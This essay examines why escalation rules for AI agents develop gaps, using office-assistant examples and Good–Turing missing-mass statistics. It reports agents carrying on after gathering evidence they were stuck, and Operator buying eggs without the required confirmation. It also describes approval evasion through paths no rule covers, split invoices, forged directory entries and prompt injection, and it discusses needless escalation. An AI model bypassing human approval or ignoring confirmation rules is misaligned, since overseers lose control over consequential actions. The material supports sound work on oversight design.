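# Why escalation rules for AI agents keep developing gaps when attackers, environments and other agents change

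## What an escalation rule is and when it has a gap

An escalation rule is a condition, set in advance, under which an AI agent must stop and pass a decision to a person or a higher authority, for example "Ask before spending more than 500 dollars." Companies write these rules so that an agent can work without constant supervision but still stops at the few steps where a mistake would be serious. Whoever writes the rules has to guess which situations will need a person. If they miss one, the rules have a gap, and the agent continues without notifying anyone.

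### What agents do and why they hand decisions over

An agent is a program built around a language model that, unlike a chatbot, acts as well as producing text. It reads material, calls tools (software functions that send an email or make a payment, for example), takes in the result and selects the next step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes the common design as a loop of thought, action and observation that repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. Agents now do ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one that prepares key parts of the accounting team's month-end close, from journal entries to reconciliations. In December 2026 OpenAI extended its always-on personal assistants, known as dots, to the ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes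 a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

That last clause is an escalation. Sometimes the agent needs one because it lacks information the person has. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that has no maximum delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders or known only to the manager. In other cases the agent has all the information but needs to escalate because of the consequences of a mistake. A chatbot's mistake is usually a wrong statement, which a reader can still reject. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls an agent's mistake "operational" and notes that an early irreversible action limits every later correction. The agent also tends to proceed without logging its assumption or giving a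 person a chance to step in.

Stopping shouldn't be left to the agent's discretion, because agents can find the evidence that they are stuck and still keep going. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on faults that persisted whatever they did. Without an explicit escalation tool, the agents gathered sufficient evidence of the fault in 98.6% of runs, after about seven and a half steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. Giving the agents a tool for calling a human reduced this considerably, but it also created a risk that they would give up too early on faults they could have fixed.

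### The usual form of the rule

Roitman's guide puts the typical escalation rule in one line, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

Escalate if and only if p < τ, or a ∈ I, or c > B.

Here a is the proposed action, p is the estimated probability that it will succeed, and τ is a confidence threshold. The list I contains irreversible actions, c is the cost of the action, and B is the amount the agent may spend without approval. The agent escalates if any one of the conditions is met.

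*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the threshold by assuming that a human check costs c_ℓ in labour, a wrong action costs c_w and a correct action costs nothing. If p is the probability that the action is correct, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, so escalation is cheaper whenever p < 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. For example, if a clerk's check costs 5 dollars and a wrong payment costs 100 dollars to fix, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 95% likely to be correct. If the agent's estimate is ten points too high, it will act alone when the true probability is only 85%, accepting an expected loss of 15 dollars to save the 5 dollars for a check.

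Errors of that size are common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated its accuracy at 80% on average when it was actually 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Fine-tuning helped one model apply the threshold perfectly when the researchers supplied the accuracy figure. When they withheld it, the model made figures up and its decisions were right about 84% of the time.

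This matters because the confidence condition is the only part of the formula that could trigger escalation in a situation nobody thought to list. Better calibration would make the condition more reliable, but it would still miss some of these situations, because p measures only how likely the action is to succeed at the task as given. An agent can be justifiably 99% sure of completing a step that its owner would have wanted to hear about first.

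The list and the budget need no such estimate, and products rely heavily on them. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, published in 2025 for an early web-browsing agent, sorted actions by severity and ease of reversal, and required safeguards such as explicit confirmation for financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. Products will probably come to rely more on budgets. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, makes the user approve each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that the company expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Once users stop approving each purchase and only set limits, they depend on a rule that picks out the unusual ones.

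A hypothetical office assistant at a small company reads the company's email, files documents and pays invoices. It must ask a person before making any payment above 500 dollars, deleting anything or messaging an outside recipient. The payment limit is a budget, and the other two rules are entries on a list. These rules are ordinary; for example, the sample policies in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) include approval for emails to recipients outside trusted lists and escalation of payments above a threshold.

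### Three kinds of gap

A gap is a situation in which the purpose of the rules calls for escalation but no rule triggers it. The definition applies to the whole set of rules, so there is no gap if the payment rule misses a case but the deletion rule catches it. A gap doesn't require harm, because the rules are just as incomplete when the outcome happens to be good. Whether there is a gap also depends on the rules' purpose, which the rules themselves seldom state. A workable test is whether the people who wrote the rules would have wanted the agent to stop if they had known all the facts. They may disagree, and then it is unclear whether a gap exists.

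The simplest kind of gap is a missing trigger, where no rule mentions the situation. Suppose an outside bookkeeper requests access to a shared folder that contains salary records, and the assistant clicks "allow". It has made no payment, deleted nothing and sent no message (the file service sends the notification), so no rule applies. Yet the rule about outside recipients was surely meant to keep company information from leaving without a person's consent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists nearly this case as a threat called approval evasion, in which the agent reaches a consequential effect by a path the approval rule was not written to cover. Tallam proposes attaching approval to the capability, here exposing company data to outsiders, instead of to the named action. A default-deny rule goes further by requiring approval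 for everything not expressly permitted.

A stale trigger, which checks a feature that no longer tracks the rule's purpose, is harder to notice because a rule on the subject exists. Suppose a cleaning firm used to bill the company 1,200 dollars a month, and a person looked at each bill. The firm then switches to weekly invoices of 300 dollars. The same money now leaves in four payments, each too small to trigger a review, so nobody sees them. The amounts the rule checks are accurate, but the size of a single payment no longer indicates much about how much money is going out. Tallam describes a related problem called tool chain abuse, in which steps that policy permits individually add up to an effect that policy would forbid.

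With falsified evidence, the rule covers the situation and checks the right feature, but the information about that feature is false. For example, an attacker gets an outside address into the staff directory under the name of a new colleague. The assistant looks the address up, finds it listed as internal, and sends the document without asking. This is a gap even though the recipient was an outsider and the rule therefore applied, because the definition depends on whether the rule fires in operation. A rule can fire only on the evidence available to it.

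A missing trigger needs a new rule, a stale trigger needs a better measure, and falsified evidence needs to be replaced with evidence from a source the attacker cannot write to. Changing the 500-dollar limit would not fix the gaps involving the salary folder or the forged directory entry.

### Failures that are not gaps

Many escalation failures have causes that better coverage would not fix. A rule may correctly send a request to a person who then approves it without reading it. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a standard for recording joint work by people and agents, and they say their protocol cannot defend against this kind of approval.

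An agent may also break a clear rule. In February 2025 the NZ Herald carried a reporter's account of OpenAI's Operator buying eggs without asking for the required confirmation. OpenAI said that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The rule explicitly covered purchases, so it had no gap here. Whether this sort of failure can happen depends on how the rule is enforced. If the 500-dollar limit is a sentence in the model's instructions, the model may fail to follow it. If separate software blocks any larger payment until a person signs, the payment stays blocked even when the model makes a mistake. The salary folder would go out under either arrangement, because the rule has no condition that covers it.

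The opposite error is needless escalation, where a rule fires although its purpose does not call for it. For example, an assistant might stop to ask whether it may delete a duplicate draft that it created a minute earlier. Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one person, so each needless question takes time to answer and can also delay a question that only the person can answer. They also mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that managers can adjust when staffing is tight. That is sensible, but it means that what reaches a person depends partly on staffing. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark for deciding when to escalate, tries to limit needless questions by telling the model that being about to commit an action is not enough reason to ask. The step must also be materially risky, for instance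 destructive, costly or hard to reverse.

Reducing needless escalations tends to create gaps, and vice versa. A company could close every gap by requiring approval for every action, but it would then have no use for the agent, and the person approving would probably grow tired and click "approve" without reading.

### Whether experience closes the gaps

A situation type is a class of circumstances that a rule-writer would treat alike. The number of new types one counts depends on how narrowly the types are defined. For example, "a supplier splits its bills" may be one type or a dozen. A type is unseen if it has not yet appeared in the log, and uncovered if no rule yet handles it. The office assistant may have opened folders to outsiders twenty times without a rule that handles this, which makes the type seen but uncovered. A 90,000-dollar invoice from a new country would be unseen but covered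 by an existing rule.

If situations come from a stationary source, meaning one whose probabilities do not change over time, the log is a fair sample of what is to come. Rare types will still turn up late, but the odds of each stay where they were. Three things can spoil this:

- Drift is change in the environment that nobody aims at the rule. The cleaning firm may have moved to weekly billing because its new accounting software works that way.
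- Strategic adaptation is change in the behaviour of others who respond to the rule in their own interest. A supplier notices that small invoices get paid the same day, and bills a 1,440-dollar job as three invoices of 480 dollars. It need not lie about anything.
- Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, that the agent obeys as an instruction. Researchers usually measure it by attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated test set-up.

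None of these corresponds neatly to one kind of gap. Drift and strategic adaptation can make the same trigger stale, as the cleaning firm and the supplier do. But after the company repairs its rule, say by adding up each supplier's invoices over a month, the cleaning firm will keep billing weekly, while the supplier may look for a way around the new rule.

OpenAI, which sells agents, states the optimistic view clearly. When it introduced its enterprise product Presence in July, it wrote that after launch "production sessions and escalations reveal gaps" (OpenAI, 2026). Its coding agent Codex then proposes updates, which the customer's team can test and approve. On OpenAI's own telephone support line, this process cut handoffs to humans by 15 percentage points in ten days. The announcement also says that products, policies and user behaviour keep changing, and it presents the repairs as continuing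 work.

The handoff figure is hard to interpret as evidence about gaps. Handoffs fall both when a team removes needless escalations and when the agent fails to raise cases it should have raised. A gap, by definition, produces no escalation, so a record of escalations can show one only indirectly, through a near miss or a neighbouring case. Shahid and colleagues suggest that when reviewers repeatedly override an agent's work, thresholds may be unclear or rules may be missing. This signal requires a person to be reviewing the work already, whereas the salary folder problem would come to light through an audit or a complaint, perhaps months later. Repair lag is the time between the first appearance of a new type of situation and the adoption of a rule that covers it, and it can be long for gaps that nobody is watching.

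If the office assistant faced a fixed set of situation types, each lasting repair would leave one fewer gap to find, and experience would eventually close them all. But if new types keep arriving, the number of open gaps depends on how fast they arrive and how long each gap goes unrepaired.

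## Estimating unforeseen situations in an unchanging world

Nobody can list the situations that a company failed to foresee when it wrote its rules, but the company can estimate how often they will occur. The usual method goes back to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s (Favaro and Naulet, 2023, *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*). In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, Good (1953) credited Turing with the main formula and presented it as a way to find the chance that the next animal sampled belongs to a new species. He thought it would work equally well for vocabulary, accident proneness and chess openings. It also works for an agent's log, as long as the log comes from a stationary source.

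### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

Suppose the office assistant has handled 10,000 episodes. An episode is one task, from the initial request to the assistant's last action. Someone has sorted the episodes into situation types. A few types, such as routine invoices and meeting requests, make up most of the log, but 120 types have appeared exactly once. The company wants to know how likely episode 10,001 is to be of a type that isn't in the log.

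That probability is the missing mass, the total probability of all situation types that have not yet appeared. Adding up the observed frequencies of these types can't estimate it, because each frequency is zero, and a total of zero would mean that the assistant had already seen every type.

A better estimate comes from taking one episode out of the log and checking whether the other 9,999 include its type. If the type appeared twice or more, they do. If it appeared only once, the removed episode would have been a surprise. Doing this for every episode in turn gives exactly 120 surprises in 10,000, or 1.2%. If the episodes are independent draws from one fixed distribution, their order carries no information, and any of them could just as well have come last. The share of surprises among the removed episodes is therefore a fair estimate of the chance that the next episode will be one. This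 is the Good–Turing estimate:

Missing mass ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of episodes).

A type with probability p appears exactly once in n episodes with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), because it must appear in one of the n episodes and not in the rest. Dividing by n and summing over all types gives the average value of the estimate, the sum of p × (1 − p)^(n−1). That is also the average missing mass after n − 1 episodes, since a type adds p to the missing mass only if it has not appeared in any episode so far. The estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a log one episode shorter, whatever the probabilities are. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, trace the estimate's form and properties to this equality between the two averages.

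At 1.2%, the assistant meets a new type about once every 83 episodes, or slightly more than once a day if it handles 100 episodes daily.

Not all unseen types are gaps, because an existing rule may already cover them. The missing mass leaves out types that have appeared but that no rule covers. If the company fixed every gap as soon as its type first appeared, the chance that the next episode falls into a gap would be at most the missing mass. With slower repairs, the chance could be higher. The missing mass also doesn't account for the stakes, so a leaked salary file counts no more than an oddly formatted receipt.

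### How far to trust the figure

The estimate is accurate in absolute terms for any distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that its average squared error with n episodes is at most about 0.62/n. For 10,000 episodes, the typical error is therefore no more than 0.8 percentage points. The paper's formula gives a tighter figure when it includes the number of types seen exactly twice. If the assistant's log has 30 of these, the typical error is about 0.13 points, so the company can read its 1.2% as roughly 1.1% to 1.3%.

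Absolute error is a lenient standard for a small quantity. In their 2023 paper, Favaro and Naulet point out that even someone who always answered "zero" would have an absolute error that vanishes as the log grows. A company that needs to know whether to expect one surprise a month or ten needs a small relative error, which is the error as a share of the true value.

By that standard no method works for every distribution. Mossel and Ohannessian prove this by constructing different distributions that can produce the same log. In a simplified version, types come in pairs, and each pair is half as likely as the pair before it. Within a pair, one type is three times as likely as the other, but nobody knows which. Suppose the log contains every type up to the first member of some pair and nothing after that. The missing mass is 40% larger if the unseen partner is the more common of the two than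 if it is the rarer. Because the same log can arise in both cases, any method must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong in at least one. Collecting more data moves the problem to a later pair.

Mossel and Ohannessian prove error probabilities of only around one in 10,000, and they say they made no serious effort to improve them. Favaro and Naulet proved a much stronger result in 2023. For a log of any length from two observations up, and any relative error below 100%, some distribution makes a given method miss by more than that error with probability as close to 1 as one likes. Judging a log's completeness from its contents therefore requires some assumption about the types that have not yet appeared in it.

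Good–Turing requires a fairly mild assumption, and the log gives some indication of whether it holds. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, studied when the estimate's relative error shrinks to zero. Mossel and Ohannessian reduce their condition to a simple one: the expected number of types seen exactly once must grow without limit as the log gets longer. The estimate is the number of these types divided by n, so it is noisy when that number is small. If each type were half as likely as the one before, a log of any length would contain about 1.4 such types on average. After 10,000 episodes the estimate could only be zero, 0.01%, 0.02% and so on. The true figure would average about 0.014%, but it would vary from one log to another, and the estimate would often be far from it. A count of 120 varies much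 less relative to its size. Surprises are very rare when the tail is that thin, so the failure matters less than it may seem.

The best-studied distributions that meet the condition have regularly varying tails, which means roughly that type frequencies follow a power law. The probability of the j-th most common type is proportional to j^(−1/α), apart from a slowly changing correction, where the index α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the probability falls as 1/j², so the 200th most common type is a quarter as likely as the 100th. A larger α means a heavier tail, with more of the total probability on rare types.

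For such tails, Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, show that the relative error of Good–Turing shrinks about as fast as n^(−α/2). For 10,000 episodes and α = 0.5, that is 10%, ignoring a constant factor, which is close to the 0.13 points in 1.2% above. They also prove that no other method can achieve a faster rate across all power laws. However, Favaro and Naulet pointed out in 2023 that although a regularly varying tail guarantees that the estimate will eventually be good, no single log length is enough for all such tails, because some settle into their pattern very late.

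### The power-law forecast

A power law also lets us forecast the missing mass. According to a theorem of Samuel Karlin that Ben-Hamou and colleagues restate, the number of types seen exactly once grows roughly as n^α. Dividing this number by n gives the missing mass, which therefore falls roughly as n^(α−1).

The log also gives an estimate of α. In the long run, types seen once make up a share α of all distinct types seen, so if the assistant's log contains 240 types and 120 of them appeared once, α is about 0.5. Real collections can have a similar share. Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, counted 31,534 different words in Shakespeare's works, 14,376 of which occur only once, a share of 0.46. They estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more.

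With α = 0.5, a log a hundred times larger would contain ten times as many types seen once, or 1,200. Out of a million episodes that is 0.12%, a tenth of the original figure. The forecast depends heavily on the index:

| Episodes logged | Missing mass if α = 0.3 | Missing mass if α = 0.5 | Missing mass if α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.60% |
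| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.12% | 0.30% |

Under a stationary heavy-tailed distribution, the rules are never complete because new types of situation keep appearing. Their total number grows without limit, but they become steadily rarer. With α = 0.5, going from 10,000 to 20,000 episodes turns up about 99 new types, and going from one million to two million turns up about 990. The second doubling brings ten times as many new types but takes a hundred times as many episodes. If traffic is steady, whoever maintains the rules has fewer new types to handle each month.

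Collecting enough episodes can take a very long time. At 100 episodes a day, the assistant needs 100 days to log 10,000 episodes and about 27 years to log a million. A vendor that pooled logs from a thousand similar customers could collect a million episodes in ten days, but the pooled rate of surprises would be an average across those customers. A firm with unusual suppliers would have a higher rate than the pooled one, and its own log would be too short to measure the difference.

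### How far ahead new types can be counted

A company might also want to know how many new types to expect over the next year, for instance to decide how many rule writers it needs. This number differs from the missing mass, which concerns only the next episode, and from the total number of types that exist. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) illustrates the last distinction with software, where the number of bugs in a program differs from the number that users will run into in a given period.

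In 1956, Good and G. H. Toulmin published the classic method for estimating how many new species further sampling would find. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) explains it with the case that started the field. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. The answer, in the form Good and Toulmin later gave it, alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on), which gives an estimate of 75 new species.

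The same sum works for the assistant. If 120 types have appeared once, 30 twice, 15 three times and 9 four times, the forecast of new types in the next 10,000 episodes is 120 − 30 + 15 − 9 + …, which comes to about 99. The first term is the number the company would see if new types kept appearing in 1.2% of episodes. That is too high because each new type found leaves fewer to find, and the later terms correct for this.

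The formula becomes unreliable for periods longer than the log. For a period t times as long as the log, it multiplies the first count by t, the second by t², the third by t³ and so on. With t = 3, the assistant's sum begins 360 − 270 + 405 − 729, and small random variations in the counts cause large errors in the result. Orlitsky and colleagues reduce these errors by giving less weight to the later terms. Their method gives reliable forecasts up to a multiple of the log's length that grows in proportion to ln n, and they prove that no method can do better without assumptions about the distribution. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9, so the assistant's log can support a forecast over roughly nine times its own length, though the exact multiple depends on how much error the company will accept.

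Accuracy declines well before that limit. Polyanskiy and Wu (2019), in *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation*, worked out how quickly the best possible forecast improves with more data. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, halving the error takes 4 times as much data when the forecast covers a period as long as the log, 16 times as much when it covers three times the log, and about 1,000 times as much when it covers nine times the log. (The error here is a share of the largest number of new types that could possibly appear.)

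The hundredfold forecast lies far beyond this range, so it depends on the power law. For such distant forecasts, Eriksson multiplies the number of types seen so far by (1 + t)^α − 1. For the assistant, with 240 types seen and a log that grows a hundredfold, this gives 240 × 9, or 2,160 new types. Favaro and Naulet (2021), in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations*, had already proved that forecasts of this kind can reach much further than log n if the tail follows a power law closely enough. They also warn that data can show that a power law is wrong but can never prove that it is right, which applies to the table above as well. The forecaster therefore needs some independent reason to expect a power law, such as knowledge of how the data arise.

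That reason is only suggestive for an office assistant. Favaro and Naulet found power-law behaviour in data on email communication and Twitter posts, and they cite similar findings for website visits and edits to web pages. An assistant that works through a company's inbox handles similar material, but a pattern in messages may not carry over to the types of situation a rule-writer would distinguish, so a company should check its own log before relying on the forecast.

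### Why this is the natural first model

Three conditions lie behind all of these results:

- The episodes must be independent draws. Eriksson notes that butterflies of one species tend to turn up together, so it is more plausible to treat whole days of trapping as independent than single specimens. An agent's episodes may cluster in the same way.
- One fixed distribution must produce the whole log and the future episodes too.
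- Whoever sorts the episodes must use the same types throughout. If a new reviewer starts dividing "supplier query" into five narrower types halfway through, the log will show a burst of discoveries although nothing in the inbox has changed.

No real log fully meets these conditions. Ben-Hamou and colleagues concede that the standard applications don't either, since the words in a sentence depend on one another, but they defend the simple case as a base for more elaborate models. The simple case also requires very little of a company with an agent's log, which only has to sort what has already happened into types and count the types that appeared once. The company doesn't have to imagine any unforeseen situation or guess its probability.

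The model also correctly gives unforeseen situations a probability above zero, which checking the rules against past cases cannot do. It shows why a short pilot is weak evidence. With α = 0.5, the assistant's missing mass after 500 episodes would have been about 5.4%, or one new type in every 19 episodes. If the world is stationary and repairs last, the model supports OpenAI's optimism about repairing gaps after launch, even if the tail is heavy and the list of types never ends.

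A company can test the model on its own records by splitting the log in half. If the assistant's 10,000 episodes come from a fixed power law with α = 0.5, the first 5,000 should contain about 170 types and the second 5,000 should add about 70 new ones. If the second half adds 150, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, and the company shouldn't count on surprises falling to 0.12%.

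## Why the estimate fails when the source of situations changes

If a log fails the split-half test, the source of situations may have changed while the company was collecting the log. The Good–Turing estimate then describes past conditions, not the ones the company's assistant will meet next. The size of the error depends on how much the source has changed and whether the rules cover the situations that have become more common.

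### How far the uncovered share can move

Call the distribution behind past episodes P and the one behind future episodes Q. The total variation distance measures how far apart they are. To calculate it, take the change in each situation type's probability, ignore the sign, add up the changes and halve the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |q_i − p_i|

Here p_i and q_i are the probabilities of type i under P and Q. The sum counts traffic that moves between types twice, once as a loss for one type and once as a gain for another. Halving it gives the distance, which is the share of traffic that has moved from one type to another.

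Now let U be the set of types that no rule covers. Its total probability changes by the sum of q_i − p_i over the types in U. This sum is largest when U contains every type that gained traffic and none that lost any, in which case it equals the total of all gains, which is TV(P, Q). If U contains only the types that lost traffic, its probability falls by the same amount. In general, then:

P(U) − TV(P, Q) ≤ Q(U) ≤ P(U) + TV(P, Q)

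Suppose uncovered types made up 1.2% of the office assistant's past traffic, and 3% of all traffic has since shifted from some types to others. The uncovered share could now be anywhere from zero to 4.2%. It is 4.2% if all the shifted traffic went from routine invoices to requests that no rule covers. It is zero if the company has retired the web form that produced all the uncovered requests. It is still 1.2% if meeting requests replaced invoices and rules cover both.

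A 3% shift is harmless for many purposes. For example, by the same argument, software that sorted 95% of past episodes correctly would still sort at least 92% correctly after the shift. But the uncovered share starts out so small that the same shift can more than triple it.

The old log can't narrow the range, because it contains no episodes from Q. Changes in the mix of familiar types can raise or lower the uncovered share. Entirely new types, which have zero probability under P, can only add to the unseen share because they cannot be in the log. They also add to the uncovered share unless an existing rule happens to apply to them.

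### New types that arrive in bursts

Suppose a vendor runs the office assistant for about fourteen small companies, which together produce 10,000 episodes a week. Every Monday one new situation type appears, perhaps because a large supplier has changed its billing software. It makes up 0.5% of traffic, or about 50 episodes a week, for 20 weeks, then disappears. An older type of the same size also disappears each Monday, so total traffic stays level. All the other types are common and familiar.

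On Sunday night the vendor computes the Good–Turing estimate from the week's log. The new type has appeared about 50 times. A type this common has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of appearing exactly once in a week, so it adds nothing to the count of types seen once, and the estimate is zero. On Monday another type arrives that is missing from the log, and it makes up 0.5% of the coming week's traffic. The estimate is therefore too low by 0.5 percentage points. This equals the total variation distance between the two weeks, so it is the largest error the bound allows.

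The estimate fails because it ignores the order of events. Of the 50 episodes, only the first was a surprise when it arrived. If the vendor removes that episode afterwards, the other 49 are still in the log, but the surprise disappears from the calculation. The order would not matter in a stationary log, but it matters here because all 50 episodes came after Monday morning.

If the vendor updates its log after every episode, only the first of the 50, or 0.01% of traffic, is of an unseen type. The other 49 are of a type already in the log, but no rule covers them until someone writes one.

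Suppose the repair lag is four weeks, so a new type appears in about 200 episodes before a rule covers it. From the fourth week on, four types are uncovered at any time, and together they make up 2% of traffic. Each Monday the vendor adds a rule for one of them and another type appears. After a year the vendor has written about 48 working rules, and the uncovered share is still 2%. Under a stationary power law with α = 0.5, the missing mass would have fallen by a factor of about seven over the same year.

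### Turnover rate times repair lag

The general formula is short:

Uncovered share ≥ r × L

The turnover rate r is the share of traffic that shifts each week to new types that no existing rule handles, and L is the repair lag in weeks. In the example, r is 0.5% a week and L is four weeks, so the formula gives 2%. Cutting the lag to one day would reduce this to about 0.07%, and a twelve-week lag would raise it to 6%. These figures are minimums because the formula leaves out rare old types that no rule covers.

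In queueing theory, this result is called Little's law. The average number of customers in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time they stay. Here, uncovered types correspond to the customers. The result holds even if new types arrive irregularly, as long as the long-run averages are stable.

The floor rests on several assumptions, and each one suggests a way to lower it or a reason to distrust it:

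- No existing rule covers the new types. If a broadly worded rule already catches four out of five of them, r falls to 0.1% a week and the floor to 0.4%.
- Each type lasts longer than the repair lag. If new types died out after two weeks, only two would be open at once and the uncovered share would be 1%. The repairs would then all come too late to be of use.
- The lag must be an average weighted by traffic, because people tend to notice common problems sooner. Suppose each week brings one type with 0.4% of traffic, which the vendor repairs in a week, and ten types with 0.01% each, which take ten weeks. The uncovered share is 0.4% × 1 + 0.1% × 10, or 1.4%. Multiplying the total turnover by the plain average lag of about nine weeks would give 4.6%, which is far too high.
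- Repairs last and do not themselves produce new types. If other parties respond to each new rule by changing their behaviour, r depends partly on the repairs.

Not every uncovered situation is a gap, because most new situations don't require a person. If one new type in ten does, and 2% of traffic is uncovered, gaps make up about 0.2% of all traffic, or 20 episodes a week.

The vendor can measure r from its log by calculating, for each week, the share of traffic in types that had not appeared in any earlier week and that no rule already covered. This gives 0.5% in the example, where Good–Turing gives zero. But this only measures past turnover, so the vendor still needs some reason to think that next month will be similar.

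### New types that appear only once

Now suppose the same amount of novelty arrives as 50 new types each week, each of which occurs once and never returns. The week's log contains 50 types seen exactly once among 10,000 episodes, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0.5%. The following week, 0.5% of episodes are again new, so the estimate is correct even though the source keeps changing.

| | One new type a week, with 50 episodes a week | 50 new types a week, with one episode each |
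|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing estimate from one week's log | 0% | 0.5% |
| Next week's traffic in types missing from that log | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Uncovered traffic with a repair lag of four weeks | 2% | 0.5% |
| Uncovered traffic with a repair lag of one day | 0.07% | 0.5% |

One-off types make the forecast too low. Suppose the first week's log contains 50 familiar types as well as 50 one-off types. Half of its 100 types have then appeared exactly once, which suggests a power law with α = 0.5. Under that law, the rate of new types should fall to about 0.16%, or 16 a week, once the log is ten times as long, but the vendor will still be getting 50 a week.

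A vendor that keeps recalculating α will notice that its first forecast was wrong. After ten weeks the log contains 550 types, 500 of which have appeared only once, so the new estimate of α is 0.91. A power law with an index that close to 1 predicts hardly any decline in the rate of new types. Recalculating α from the log gradually corrects the forecast in this case, but not in the case of bursts.

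Faster repairs don't help with one-off types of situations, because a rule written after such a situation occurs will never apply again. Only a rule broad enough to cover the situation before it arises can reduce this 0.5%.

Whether novelty comes in bursts or as single events depends partly on how finely the reviewer sorts it. Fifty unusual requests from a new billing system could be one type with 50 episodes or 50 types with one episode each. The Good–Turing estimate is zero in the first case and 0.5% in the second, although the requests are the same. For the purpose of writing rules, they are one type if a single rule would handle all 50, and in that case the estimate misses them.

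### Clusters in a source that does not change

Bursts can make the estimate wrong even when all probabilities stay fixed. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) illustrates this with a "sticky" Markov chain, a random sequence in which each item depends on the one before. The next item repeats the current type with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn afresh from k equally likely types, where k is much larger than the length of the log.

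If an assistant has a 2% chance (p) after each episode of switching to a matter picked at random from one million (k), it works on each matter for about 50 episodes at a time. After 10,000 episodes it has dealt with about 200 matters, so the missing mass, the chance that an independent draw from the same source would be new, is about 99.98%. A matter counts as seen once only if the assistant dropped it after a single episode, which happens to about 2% of the 200, or four. The Good–Turing estimate divides those four by the 10,000 episodes, which gives 0.04%.

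The chance that the very next episode is new is about 2%, much lower than 99.98% because the assistant usually stays with its current matter, but still 50 times the estimate. A log ten times as long would contain about 40 matters seen once, and the estimate would again be 0.04%. More generally, Pananjady and colleagues prove that if p is at most a quarter and k is large enough relative to the log's length, the missing mass averages at least three quarters while the estimate averages no more than p. The error therefore does not shrink as the log and the number of types grow together.

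Pananjady and colleagues remove an episode's neighbours along with the episode itself before checking whether the rest of the log contains its type. The window of removed episodes has to be longer than the chain's mixing time, roughly the number of steps it takes for the starting point to stop mattering. For p = 2%, the mixing time is between 25 and 100 steps. The average squared error of the windowed estimate is then proportional to the mixing time divided by the length of the log, apart from a logarithmic factor. They tested the estimate on simulated chains and on sequences from natural language text, where it could do much better than ordinary Good–Turing.

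This method corrects for clustering but not for turnover. It works because the chain keeps returning to the same long-run probabilities, so distant parts of the log are a fair guide to the future. If new billing systems keep replacing old ones, distant parts of the log describe systems that have since been replaced.

### Software tests that learn from their results

Software testing offers measured examples of these errors. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer automatically generates huge numbers of inputs and runs the software on each one, looking for crashes and other faults. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating this as species discovery, where each input is like a trapped animal and each new path through the code is like a new species. The chance that the next input reaches new code, called the discovery probability, is then a missing mass. It is also an upper limit on the residual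 risk, the chance that the next input reveals a bug when none has turned up so far.

Blackbox fuzzers make random changes to a fixed collection of starting inputs, so their source is stationary. Greybox fuzzers, which are more popular, add any input that reaches new code to the collection and then vary that input too. Each addition changes the probabilities of later inputs, and a particular bug usually becomes easier to find as the run goes on. Researchers call the resulting error in the estimate adaptive bias.

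Böhme ran AFL, a widely used greybox fuzzer, on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias, which decreased with more data. But three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk of a greybox run. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches the permitted level might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to get the true risk that low.

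*Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) describes how the team established this. They modified another greybox fuzzer, LibFuzzer, to calculate the true discovery probability during a run, then compared that probability with the Good–Turing estimate and an older estimate that goes back to Laplace. Each run used a billion inputs. The team also simulated both kinds of fuzzing, and in the greybox simulation the probability of hitting a given bug rose as the collection grew.

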